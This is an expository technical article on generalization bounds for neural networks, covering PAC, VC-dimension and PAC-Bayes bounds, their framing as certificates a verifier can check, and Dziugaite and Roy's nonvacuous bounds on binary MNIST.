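# Nonvacuous generalization bounds as checkable certificates for neural networks

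## What a generalization bound states and what it would mean to check one

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how often a machine-learning model errs on new data, computed from the data at hand and a description of the model. Statistical learning theory has produced such bounds since Vapnik and Chervonenkis built its basic tools in 1969 and 1970. They are usually called PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct", after Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework. For decades, the bounds that applied to large neural networks were uninformative because they allowed error rates above 100%. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) reported what they believed to be the first informative bounds for networks with far more adjustable weights than training examples. Such a bound can serve as a certificate, which is a number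 that one party gives another along with everything needed to recompute it, so that the recipient doesn't have to trust the sender.

### Population risk and empirical risk

Suppose a developer has trained an image classifier on a sample S of n = 50,000 labelled pictures. The classifier sorts pictures into ten equally common classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The theory assumes that each labelled picture in S came independently from an unknown data distribution D, which is a probability distribution over pairs of picture and correct label. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and everything below depends on it.

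Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The population risk R(h) of a classifier h is its expected score on a fresh pair from D, in other words the share of new pictures it would get wrong in the long run. The empirical risk R̂(h) is its average score over the n pairs in S. The developer can compute R̂(h) exactly. Nobody can compute R(h), and R(h) is what a user cares about. (The phrase "generalization error" is treacherous here. Langford reports it as another name for the population risk, while other authors use it for the difference between the two risks.)

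A low empirical risk does not by itself show that the population risk is low. A program could store all 50,000 training pictures with their labels, look up each picture it receives, and answer "aeroplane" for any picture not in the table. Its empirical risk would be zero. On new pictures it would be right only about the aeroplanes, so its population risk would be 90%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use a similar lookup predictor as their first example of overfitting in *Understanding Machine Learning*, and admit that it seems rather artificial.

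Real networks can behave the same way. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on the test pictures, about what guessing would achieve. The same network trained on the true labels, also without explicit regularization, reached 100% on the training pictures and 85.75% on the test pictures, so the two cases could not be distinguished by training accuracy alone.

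*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the classical account, in which these networks can express only simple rules and so should have a high training error on random labels. The experiment contradicts this account, but it does not imply that deep networks generalize badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more careful reading, that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak and must also use some fact about the trained network or its data.

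### From one fixed model to a list

Suppose first that the developer picked h before any picture arrived. Each picture then acts like a toss of the same biased coin, which lands on "wrong" with probability R(h), and R̂(h) is the share of tosses that did. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the resulting limit in a few lines. Hoeffding's inequality states that for scores between 0 and 1 and any t > 0,

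E[exp(tn(R(h) − R̂(h)))] ≤ exp(nt²/8).

Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applied to the exponential above, it limits the chance that the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than s:

P(R(h) − R̂(h) > s) ≤ exp(nt²/8 − nts).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Set this equal to δ, a failure probability of one's choosing, and solve for s. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S,

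R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.01, the added term is 0.0068. So if a classifier fixed beforehand gets 10% of the sample wrong, the limit on its population risk is about 10.7%.

This formula does not apply when a model is tested on the pictures it was trained on. For the lookup table, it gives an upper limit of 0.7% on the error rate, although the table errs on 90% of new pictures. The formula assumes that each score is a toss of a coin with bias R(h), but the table was built from the same pictures used to test it, so its scores are zero by construction.

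The repair is to demand a guarantee for every model that training might have produced. Let the developer write down a list of M models before the pictures arrive, and let training choose only from that list. Each model has its own set of misleading samples, on which its empirical risk falls short of its population risk by more than s, and each such set has probability at most exp(−2ns²). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David draw these sets as ovals inside a circle of all possible samples. The ovals together cannot cover more than the sum of their areas, which is all that the "union bound" amounts to. The chance that S misleads about even one model on the list is thus at most M·exp(−2ns²). Solving for s again gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all h on the list at once,

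R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Here ln M is the complexity term, which Alquier attributes to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. Going from one model to a million raises the added term only from 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. But the limit becomes useless once the list is long enough to allow memorisation. To include a lookup table for every way of labelling even one known set of 50,000 pictures, the list needs 10^50,000 entries. Then ln M is about 115,000, and the limit is 107% for a model with no training errors.

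The models need not share δ equally. Langford gives each model a weight P(h) before the data arrive, with weights that sum to at most 1, and allots it the failure probability δP(h). The term ln M then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so a model that the developer favoured in advance gets a tighter limit. Langford calls these weights a "prior", in quotation marks, because they are arbitrary and need not express anyone's beliefs. Networks with real-valued parameters form an infinite family, so ln M is infinite. Classical theory replaces ln M with a term based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The PAC-Bayes theorem instead uses a divergence between two distributions over models.

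### What "with probability 1 − δ" refers to

Alquier's example of a final bound is that, with probability at least 0.99, the population risk is at most 0.12. The probability is over the random draw of the 50,000 pictures. If many developers each drew a fresh sample from D and repeated the whole procedure, on average at most one in a hundred would get a false bound. The 0.99 is not the probability that a particular classifier errs on at most 12% of new pictures, because once the classifier exists, R(h) is a fixed though unknown number that either is or is not at most 0.12.

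The difference matters most when no classifier can do well. Suppose the labels in D are pure noise, so that every classifier has a population risk of 90%. Any certificate of 12% is then certainly false, whatever its δ. With δ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the probability of drawing a sample that permits such a certificate is at most 1%, but a recipient cannot tell from the arithmetic that the draw was unlucky. A smaller δ gives more protection and loosens the bound only slightly. Because the bound depends on δ through a logarithm, lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the single-model term only from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

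The limit also concerns an average over D. It gives no assurance about any particular picture or about pictures from a different source.

### Vacuous and nonvacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous when it is no better than a limit that holds for every model. For classification, the conventional threshold is an error of 100%. This is a weak standard, because a bound of 95% for a ten-class classifier counts as nonvacuous even though random guessing is wrong only 90% of the time. For language models, whose loss is usually not an error rate, the natural threshold is the loss of uniform guessing.

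The list formula can reach that line even at zero empirical risk, because its added term hits 1 once ln M + ln(1/δ) equals 2n. For 50,000 pictures, this happens when the list is so long that naming one entry takes about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. Finiteness alone therefore helps very little. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention, as a finite class, all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10^9 bits can implement. The list formula would need some 350 million pictures to give that class a limit below 100%.

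A nonvacuous bound may still be far from the true error rate. Dziugaite and Roy obtained error bounds of 16–22% for networks on a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, while bounds computed from held-out images were about 3%. Alquier notes that we also can't tell from a numerical certificate whether a larger sample would improve the figure or whether the family of models can do no better.

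Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, conclude that existing bounds are too often vacuous or loose to certify practical networks. They propose certifying an empirical indicator of generalization instead, based on how the training loss changes under perturbations of the weights. Their proof shows that the indicator has the claimed value, but they state that it does not establish the link between the indicator and the true generalization gap. A theorem does link a bound to the population risk, even when the bound is loose. Whether a bound of 20% is good enough depends on what the recipient needs to rule out, and it does not help someone who needs an error below 5%.

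### Prover and verifier

Langford presents bounds as a game, an "interactive proof of learning", in which a "Learner" tries to convince a "Verifier" that learning has occurred. The Learner is more commonly called the prover. The prover trains the model and claims a bound, and the verifier must decide whether to accept the claim without trusting the prover. In Langford's protocol for the weighted list, the prover first commits to the weights P(h), the verifier draws the sample and gives it to the prover, the prover returns a classifier, and the verifier evaluates the bound.

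Such a protocol needs to be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid bound can get the verifier to accept it. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false bound accepted except with small probability. Both notions come from the theory of interactive proofs and also underlie PAC verification, in which an untrusted prover helps the verifier find a model nearly as good as the best in a class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits PAC verification to Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff. The definition in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) requires soundness even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

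The bound for a single fixed model does not protect against a prover who cheats by submitting the lookup table. The list bound does, because it holds for all M models at once, except on a fraction δ of samples. It therefore applies whether the prover found h by honest training or by searching the list for the model whose empirical risk most understates its true risk. The optimizer, random seed and number of training passes do not appear in the inequality, so the verifier need not trust any claims about them. The verifier does need assurance that the prover fixed the list and its weights before seeing S, and that S is an independent draw from D.

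An independent draw is hard to secure in practice. Langford's verifier draws the pictures, but a company that trains a network usually collects its own data. Tan and colleagues distinguish auditing, where the verifier may see the training data, from certification, where it may not. For certification, they assume that the data set has not been forged.

A verifier could also check the training itself, either by repeating it in full or by demanding a cryptographic proof that the prover carried out every step as prescribed. Tan and colleagues estimate that such a proof would take 118,671 hours, more than thirteen years, for VGG-11, an image network, trained for 150 passes over its data. The verifier would still learn only how the weights were produced, and a correctly executed training run can overfit. To evaluate the list bound, the verifier runs the finished classifier once over the sample,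 counts the errors and does a short calculation. Training takes several hundred times as much computation, because it makes 150 passes over the data and computes gradients at each step.

This settles the matter for a list of a million models. Large networks are not chosen from such a short list, and the bounds that give meaningful numbers for them need further ingredients, each of which the verifier must also check. It remains an open question whether a prover can provide a bound for such a network that is low enough to be useful and that the verifier can check with much less computation than training, without trusting how the prover trained the model.

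## Why bounds that count parameters are vacuous for large networks

The list bound grows with the number of models that training might have chosen. For a network with real-valued weights, that number is infinite, and so is the bound. But most differences between weight settings don't change the network's answers on a finite sample. If we change one weight by a billionth, the network will almost certainly give the same 50,000 answers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted patterns of answers instead of models.

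### The VC dimension

A family of yes-or-no classifiers can produce at most 2^n patterns of answers on n inputs. Its growth function Π(n) is the largest number of patterns it can produce on any set of n inputs. The family shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every pattern on that set, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters.

For example, suppose each classifier labels points in the plane yes on one side of a straight line and no on the other. Three points at the corners of a triangle allow eight patterns of labels, and lines can produce all of them, because a line can cut off any one corner or leave all three on the same side. Lines cannot produce every pattern on four points. If one point lies within the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from those three. Otherwise the points form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite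 corners from the other pair. So the VC dimension is 3, although there are infinitely many lines.

Once n exceeds d, the growth function is at most (en/d)^d, so it no longer doubles with each new input. For lines and 50,000 points this gives about 10^14 patterns instead of 2^50,000. Up to constants, Π(n) can replace M in the list bound, and the infinite family of lines costs roughly as much as a list of 10^14 models. The textbook theorem, as Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) use it in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, gives the sample size needed for a chosen accuracy. Solved for the accuracy, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all h in the family at once,

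|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( C (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

Here C is an unspecified universal constant. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee uniform convergence because it limits the gap between the two risks for every classifier in the family. The guarantee also holds for every data distribution D.

No choice of C can make the bound useful when d is large. Suppose the family shatters some set of d inputs, and let D be uniform over that set. A sample of n draws misses about e^(−n/d) of the inputs. Because the family shatters the set, it contains a classifier that is right on every input in the sample and wrong on all the others. That classifier has an empirical risk of zero and a population risk of about e^(−n/d). A bound that holds for the whole family and every D must be at least that large, which is about 37% when d equals n and about 95% when d is twenty times n.

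### Counting weights in a network

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a sum of its inputs, weighted by adjustable weights, and applies a simple function to it, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the VC dimension of a network with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs is at most a constant times WL log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. They also proved that this bound is nearly tight, because for any W and L with W sufficiently larger than L, some ReLU network has a VC dimension of at least a constant times WL log(W/L). That network is constructed to have a high VC dimension, and a particular architecture with the same W and L may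 have a much lower one.

The construction lets a network shatter more inputs than it has weights by storing the desired labels as binary digits, with many labels in each weight. The first layer selects the weight that holds the input's label, and the later layers read that weight's digits block by block until they reach the label. A deeper network can read more digits, which explains the factor L.

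MNIST images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Dziugaite and Roy remark that 72 hidden units in a fully connected first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous on this dataset. They treat the number of weights as a typical lower limit on the VC dimension, and 784 × 72 is 56,448, just above the 55,000 images they trained on. (With all 60,000 MNIST training images, the weights would outnumber the images at 77 units.) Comparing weights with images is a rule of thumb, because the exact point at which the bound becomes vacuous depends on C. But if the VC dimension is at least 56,448, then by the shattering argument no bound of this type can go below about 38%. A network with 600 hidden units misclassified 1.8% of the test images.

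The networks in their experiments had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, and the best available upper limits on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million. Even with C = 1, which is smaller than the constant in textbook proofs, the added term for the smallest VC limit is about 2,200%. The bound also moves in the wrong direction, since going from 471,000 to 2.4 million weights multiplied the VC limit by seven while the test error fell from 1.8% to 1.5%.

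ImageNet is a larger collection, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Suppose a network with 25 million weights, almost twenty per image, answers a yes-or-no question about these images, such as whether they show a dog. If its VC dimension is at least the number of weights, no bound of this type can go below 95%. With C = 1 and d = 25 million, bringing the added term down to 10% would take 2.5 billion images.

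Real weights have limited precision, so only a limited number of labels can be hidden in their digits. With 32 bits per weight, the network belongs to a finite list of 2^(800 million) models, and the list bound applies. But even with zero training error, the bound on the true error is about 1,470%. To bring it below 100%, the network would have to be described in less than 0.15 bits per weight on average.

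### What the random-label experiment rules out

The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues suggests that ordinary training can find the bad patterns of labels a network is able to produce. If training never found them, these calculations might be too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment on several networks and left the optimizer settings unchanged. The table gives their error rates, in percent, without explicit regularization.

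| Network and data | True labels: training error | True labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 14.25 | 0 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 47.61 | 0 | 89.52 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |
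| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.47 | 40.20 | 4.80 | 99.89 |

Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted pictures with scrambled pixels and pictures of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Suppose a bound holds for every distribution D and uses only the architecture, the number of examples and the training error. CIFAR-10 with random labels is a sample from a distribution in which every classifier has a population risk of 90%. The small Inception network made no errors on that sample. For this architecture, 50,000 examples and zero training errors, the bound must therefore be at least 90%, unless the sample was in the fraction δ on which the bound may fail. Training on the true labels gives the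 same three inputs, so the bound is still at least 90%, although the network then errs on about 14% of new pictures.

This argument holds however the formula is derived, and it extends beyond the VC dimension to formulas that also depend on the optimizer, its settings or the unlabelled pictures, because none of these changed between the two runs. Zhang and colleagues make this point about uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm that measures how sensitive it is to replacing one example.

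"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al.) makes a similar point about Rademacher complexity. This measures how well the best classifier in a family can match random yes-or-no labels on the sample, on average. If the family can fit nearly any labels, its complexity is close to 1 and the resulting bound is trivial. The paper's experiments used ten or a thousand classes, but Zhang et al. expect the same behaviour with two.

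The experiment does not rule out bounds based on something that differs between the two trained networks, such as their weights. There was some reason to consider the weights, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, stopped AlexNet from fitting the random labels. Inception could still fit them perfectly with weight decay.

### Bounds based on the size of the weights

Bartlett had argued in the 1990s that the size of the weights matters more than their number. Bounds in this tradition use the margin, which is the amount by which a network's output for the correct class exceeds its highest output for any other class. If the margins are large and the weights are small, a slight change in the input cannot change the answer. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give a typical form, which ignores logarithmic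 factors:

R(h) ≤ (share of S with margin at most γ) + constant × (B L √q / (γ √n)) × ‖A₁‖ ··· ‖A_L‖ × dist.

Here B is the greatest length of an input vector, q is the number of units per layer and γ is a margin we choose. The norm ‖A_k‖ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer k can stretch a vector, and "dist" measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting values. A network that memorizes noise might need larger weights than one that finds a simple rule, and the formula would then give the memorizing network a worse bound.

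In practice these bounds were also vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated one for a ReLU network with 600 hidden units on two-class MNIST. It depends on the path norm, which is calculated by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products. For 55,000 images, the bound exceeds 100% once the path norm is more than about eleven times the margin. The usual random starting weights were already too large for a nonvacuous bound, so Dziugaite and Roy shrank them by a factor of 400. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass over the data, before the training error had fallen appreciably below chance. Penalizing the path norm helped only when the penalty was so strong that the training error settled at 20% or 30%, and even then the bound was no better than the 50% error of guessing. Dziugaite and Roy add that a better bound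 under similar assumptions may exist.

Nagarajan and Kolter found a more troubling defect, which is that the bounds can get worse with more data. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST samples of various sizes n, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, each computed from a few examples, or in this case one. They stopped training when 99% of the sample had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose as n^0.68, so doubling the data cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60%. The product of the layer norms alone grew in proportion to n, which outweighs the √n in the denominator.

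The defect depends on the training settings. With 32 examples per step, the bounds did fall as n^(−0.23), but this exponent is still only about half that of the test error. One fairly harmless explanation would be that the networks' outputs have bumps around the training examples, which would make the margins there unrepresentative. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for this.

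### Uniform convergence over only the models that training finds

All of these bounds limit the gap between the two risks for every network in a family. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example where such a bound remains vacuous even when the family contains only the networks that SGD produces on typical samples from D.

In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label, and D noise coordinates, where D (here a number) is much larger than n. The noise vector is Gaussian, with a squared length of about 32. The linear classifier starts with all weights at zero. Training takes one step, which adds y times the input to the weights for each example in the sample. The signal weights then point in the right direction, while the noise weights are the sum of the sample's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

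The classifier is right when its output multiplied by the correct label is positive. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to this product. The new noise is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights, and if D is a thousand times n, it contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier therefore errs on fewer than one in 20,000 new inputs. On a training input, the noise matches the copy stored in the weights and contributes another 32, for a total of about 36.

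Flipping the sign of all the noise in the sample, while keeping the signal and the labels, gives a mirrored sample. The total for each mirrored input is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of them wrong. Yet the mirrored sample is as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for every classifier in the family. If δ is at most one quarter, at least half of all samples are kept along with their mirror images. The bound must therefore hold for a classifier with a population risk near zero and an empirical risk of 100%, so it cannot be much below 100%.

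Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same thing in a more ordinary setting. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network misclassified all of the moved points. This experiment suggests, but does not prove, that SGD can find a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small kinks around the training data. They conjecture that deep networks generally behave this way.

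The result is less damaging for certificates than it may seem. Every classifier in the shrunken family has a tiny population risk, and the gap is large only because the empirical risk can be far too high. A verifier is concerned with the opposite error, an empirical risk that is too low, and testing the classifier on fresh examples would show how good it is. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they argue that existing techniques are in effect two-sided. These techniques include the usual ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound, which concerns a network with random weights, into a bound for a single network. In their example, such a bound cannot fall below about 22%, although the true gap is close to zero.

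### Changing the network to get a bound

If we set the noise weights to zero in this example, the classifier still has a small test error, and so few weights remain that an ordinary bound is informative. But that bound applies to the altered classifier, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original.

Negrea and colleagues use a different method to bound the risk of the original classifier. In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the trained classifier is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs. It has almost no chance of encountering one of these, but uniform convergence fails for the same reason as before. They replace the classifier with a randomized surrogate, which behaves as if someone had redrawn the first k bits of every training input and trained again. Redrawing leaves the population risk unchanged on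 average, so a bound for the surrogate also bounds the average risk of the original. For 50,000 training inputs of 100 bits each, their formula bounds the average gap by 71% when k is 20, and by less than 0.1% when k is 30.

This is a good reply to the claim that uniform convergence cannot help explain generalization, but a verifier cannot yet compute anything from it, because redrawing part of the data requires knowing its distribution, which nobody knows for photographs.

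Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that earlier work obtained small bounds by suppressing the kinks through compression, further optimization or random weights. Their survey of published bounds is consistent with this. The two bounds they list as nonvacuous on MNIST and ImageNet both apply to a modified network, and the bounds for unmodified networks are either large or restricted to shallow networks, in some cases with specially chosen training settings. Anyone relying on one of the two nonvacuous bounds therefore has to use the modified network, since the bound does not cover the original.

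## Computing a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with random weights

Dziugaite and Roy obtained their bounds by adding random noise to the weights of trained networks. The resulting network draws new weights from a distribution Q each time it classifies a picture. Its population risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over the networks h that Q produces, and its empirical risk R̂(Q) is the average of R̂(h). A PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on R(Q) in terms of R̂(Q) and a measure of how far Q is from another distribution P, which the prover must choose without looking at the sample.

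P is called the prior, like the weights in the list bound, and Q is called the posterior. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q does not have to follow from P by Bayes' rule, as Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*.

### The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem

The theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence in two forms. KL(Q‖P) compares distributions over weights. It is the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, where q and p are the two densities, and its unit is the nat. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that are unlikely under P. The binary kl compares two coins:

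kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If a coin lands on "wrong" with probability b, the chance that a fraction a of n tosses land on "wrong" is roughly exp(−n·kl(a‖b)). A large kl(a‖b) therefore means that a coin with probability b is unlikely to produce the fraction a.

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that n is at least 8, and that P does not depend on S. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, for all Q at once,

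kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

For a verifier, the most important property of the bound is that it holds for all Q at once. As with the list bound, the prover may therefore search for the Q with the lowest bound after seeing S, provided that P does not change. The list bound is nearly a special case. If P puts weight P(h) on each model h in a list and Q always produces the same model h, then KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), which is the complexity term of the weighted list bound.

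McAllester proved a PAC-Bayes theorem in 1999, and Langford and Seeger gave it the kl form in 2001. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2004) replaced a term ln(2n) with ln(2√n). In Maurer's example with 10,000 data points, this lowers the failure probability of an unchanged bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. Other versions shrink the term further but multiply KL(Q‖P) by a constant above 1, which makes the bound looser overall for neural networks because their KL term is in the thousands.

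### Why the theorem holds

The proof rests on a fact about a single fixed network h, which is Maurer's moment bound:

E_S[exp(n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)))] ≤ 2√n.

Suppose each score is 0 or 1, and let r = R(h). The probability of exactly k errors is the number of ways to choose k of the n examples, times r^k (1 − r)^(n−k). When k errors occur, the exponential equals (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) divided by r^k (1 − r)^(n−k). Multiplying the two cancels r, so the mean is a sum over k that depends only on n. Stirling's formula for factorials shows that this sum is at most 2√n. For scores between 0 and 1, Maurer uses convexity to show that 0-or-1 scores with the same mean are the worst case.

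Now average over networks drawn from P. Because P does not depend on S, we can swap the two averages, so the quantity

Z(S) = E_{h∼P}[exp(n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)))]

also has a mean of at most 2√n over the draw of S. This is the only step that needs a prior independent of the sample. Markov's inequality then gives Z(S) ≤ 2√n/δ, except on a fraction δ of samples. Q has not appeared yet, so the bad samples are the same for every Q.

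Q enters through a change of measure. To turn an average over P into an average over Q, we multiply by p/q, which gives

Z(S) ≥ E_{h∼Q}[exp(n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) − ln(q(h)/p(h)))].

By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms, we get

n·E_{h∼Q}[kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z(S) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The left-hand side averages the divergences of individual networks. The binary kl is convex, so the divergence between the average risks, kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)), is at most this average. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

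Maurer also shows that the mean in the moment bound is at least √n for 0-or-1 scores, so removing the ln(2√n) term would take a completely different proof. The term is only 6.2 nats for 60,000 examples, so it has little effect on the bound here.

### From a trained network to a number

The prover first chooses the prior P. Dziugaite and Roy used a Gaussian in which every weight varies independently with the same variance λ. They centred it on the network's random starting weights w₀ rather than on zero because of the network's symmetries. Reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the network's outputs, and KL(Q‖P) treats each ordering as different. Training mostly keeps the ordering of the starting weights, so a prior centred there is closer to where training ends. They report much better bounds as a result. In principle, a prior that treats all orderings alike could reduce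 the KL divergence by accounting for every equivalent ordering. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, so the reduction could be at most ln(600!), about 3,240 nats, but Dziugaite and Roy consider the calculation intractable.

The prior can be centred on the network's random starting weights, because the theorem requires only that the prior not depend on the data, and these weights are chosen independently of the data. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari, 2019) addresses the objection that such a prior violates the theorem.

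The prover also wants to choose λ after training. Dziugaite and Roy allowed the values λ = 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, … and gave each j a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), so that the probabilities sum to δ. This uses the weighted list again, and it adds about 12 nats to the numerator when λ is near 0.0025. The same applies to any search over priors. Someone who tries twelve prior widths and keeps the best bound must add ln 12, about 2.5 nats, to the numerator.

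The prover then trains the network in the ordinary way. The trained weights w become the centre of Q, a Gaussian in which weight i has its own variance sᵢ. More noise usually brings Q closer to P and lowers the KL term, but too much noise causes errors. To find the best compromise, the prover adjusts w, the variances and λ by gradient descent on the bound itself. The number of errors does not change smoothly with the weights, so Dziugaite and Roy replaced it with the logistic loss, scaled to be an upper limit on the error. They also replaced the exact bound, which has no simple formula, with a square-root form:

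R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(K/2),

where K is the right-hand side of the theorem. At each step, they drew one noise vector, added it to the weights and computed the gradient there. They took 200,000 such steps over the full training set, whereas the original training had needed only 20 passes. None of these shortcuts can make the final certificate invalid, because the theorem holds for whatever Q comes out. A poor optimisation only gives a worse number.

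Once Q is final, the prover computes three quantities. The KL term has a closed form for these Gaussians:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ [ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²/λ + sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) ].

A weight adds nothing to the KL term if it stays at its starting value with noise as wide as the prior's. It adds more the further it moves and the more precisely it must be set. The method therefore works for networks with far more weights than examples, as long as most weights don't need precise values. The idea is older than PAC-Bayes. Hinton and van Camp trained small networks in 1993 by minimising the sum of the squared error and a KL term, although they did not compute a bound.

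The empirical risk R̂(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks, so the prover estimates it by drawing m sets of weights and averaging their error rates on the sample. This average can be too low by chance, so the prover raises it to the largest b for which kl(average‖b) is at most ln(2/δ′)/m, where δ′ is a second failure probability. Dziugaite and Roy used 150,000 draws and δ′ = 0.01, which turns an observed 2.8% into 2.9%. With 1,000 draws, the 2.8% would become 4.8%. The extra precision takes a lot of computation, since 150,000 draws on 55,000 images require more than eight billion classifications. The final certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′ (96.5% in their case) over the draws of the sample and the weights.

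The remaining step is to invert the binary kl by finding the largest b for which kl(R̂(Q)‖b) is at most K. Dziugaite and Roy did this with five iterations of Newton's method, starting from the square-root form. Because the binary kl is convex in b, each iteration gives a value at or above the correct one, so the bound is still valid, though looser, if the iterations stop early.

### A worked example

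Take n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL term of 5,000 nats, and let R̂(Q) be 2.8% after the sampling correction. The term ln(2√n/δ) is 9.2 nats, so K = 5,009.2/60,000 = 0.0835. The square-root form gives

0.028 + √(0.0835/2) = 0.232, or 23.2%.

The first Newton step lowers this to 15.7% and the second to 15.0%, where it stays. As a check, kl(0.028‖0.150) is about 0.083.

The two figures differ because the square-root form comes from Pinsker's inequality, kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(b − a)², which allows for as much random variation as a fair coin has, whatever the error rate. Errors that occur 15% of the time vary less than that, so a sample with only 2.8% errors is stronger evidence against a 15% error rate than the inequality reflects. Here the binary kl is 0.083, while Pinsker's lower bound on it is only 0.030. The difference is greatest when the sample has no errors. With K unchanged and R̂(Q) = 0, inversion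 gives 8.0% and the square-root form gives 20.4%. When errors are rare, the bound from inversion grows roughly in proportion to K, while the square-root form grows in proportion to √K, which is much larger than K when K is small.

### Results on small networks and on MNIST

Langford and Caruana computed such bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units and data sets of several hundred examples. Their method, as Dziugaite and Roy describe it, was to find, for each weight of the trained network, the largest change that would raise the training error by no more than, say, one percentage point. These tolerances, multiplied by a common factor, set the width of Q. The method fails for large networks, where changing a single weight often has no noticeable effect on the errors. Testing weights one at a time therefore does not show how much noise the network can tolerate when all of them change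 together. Gradient descent on the bound solved this problem by adjusting all the variances jointly.

Dziugaite and Roy applied it to MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. The error rates in the table are percentages for the network with random weights.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL term (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
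| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 17.9 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
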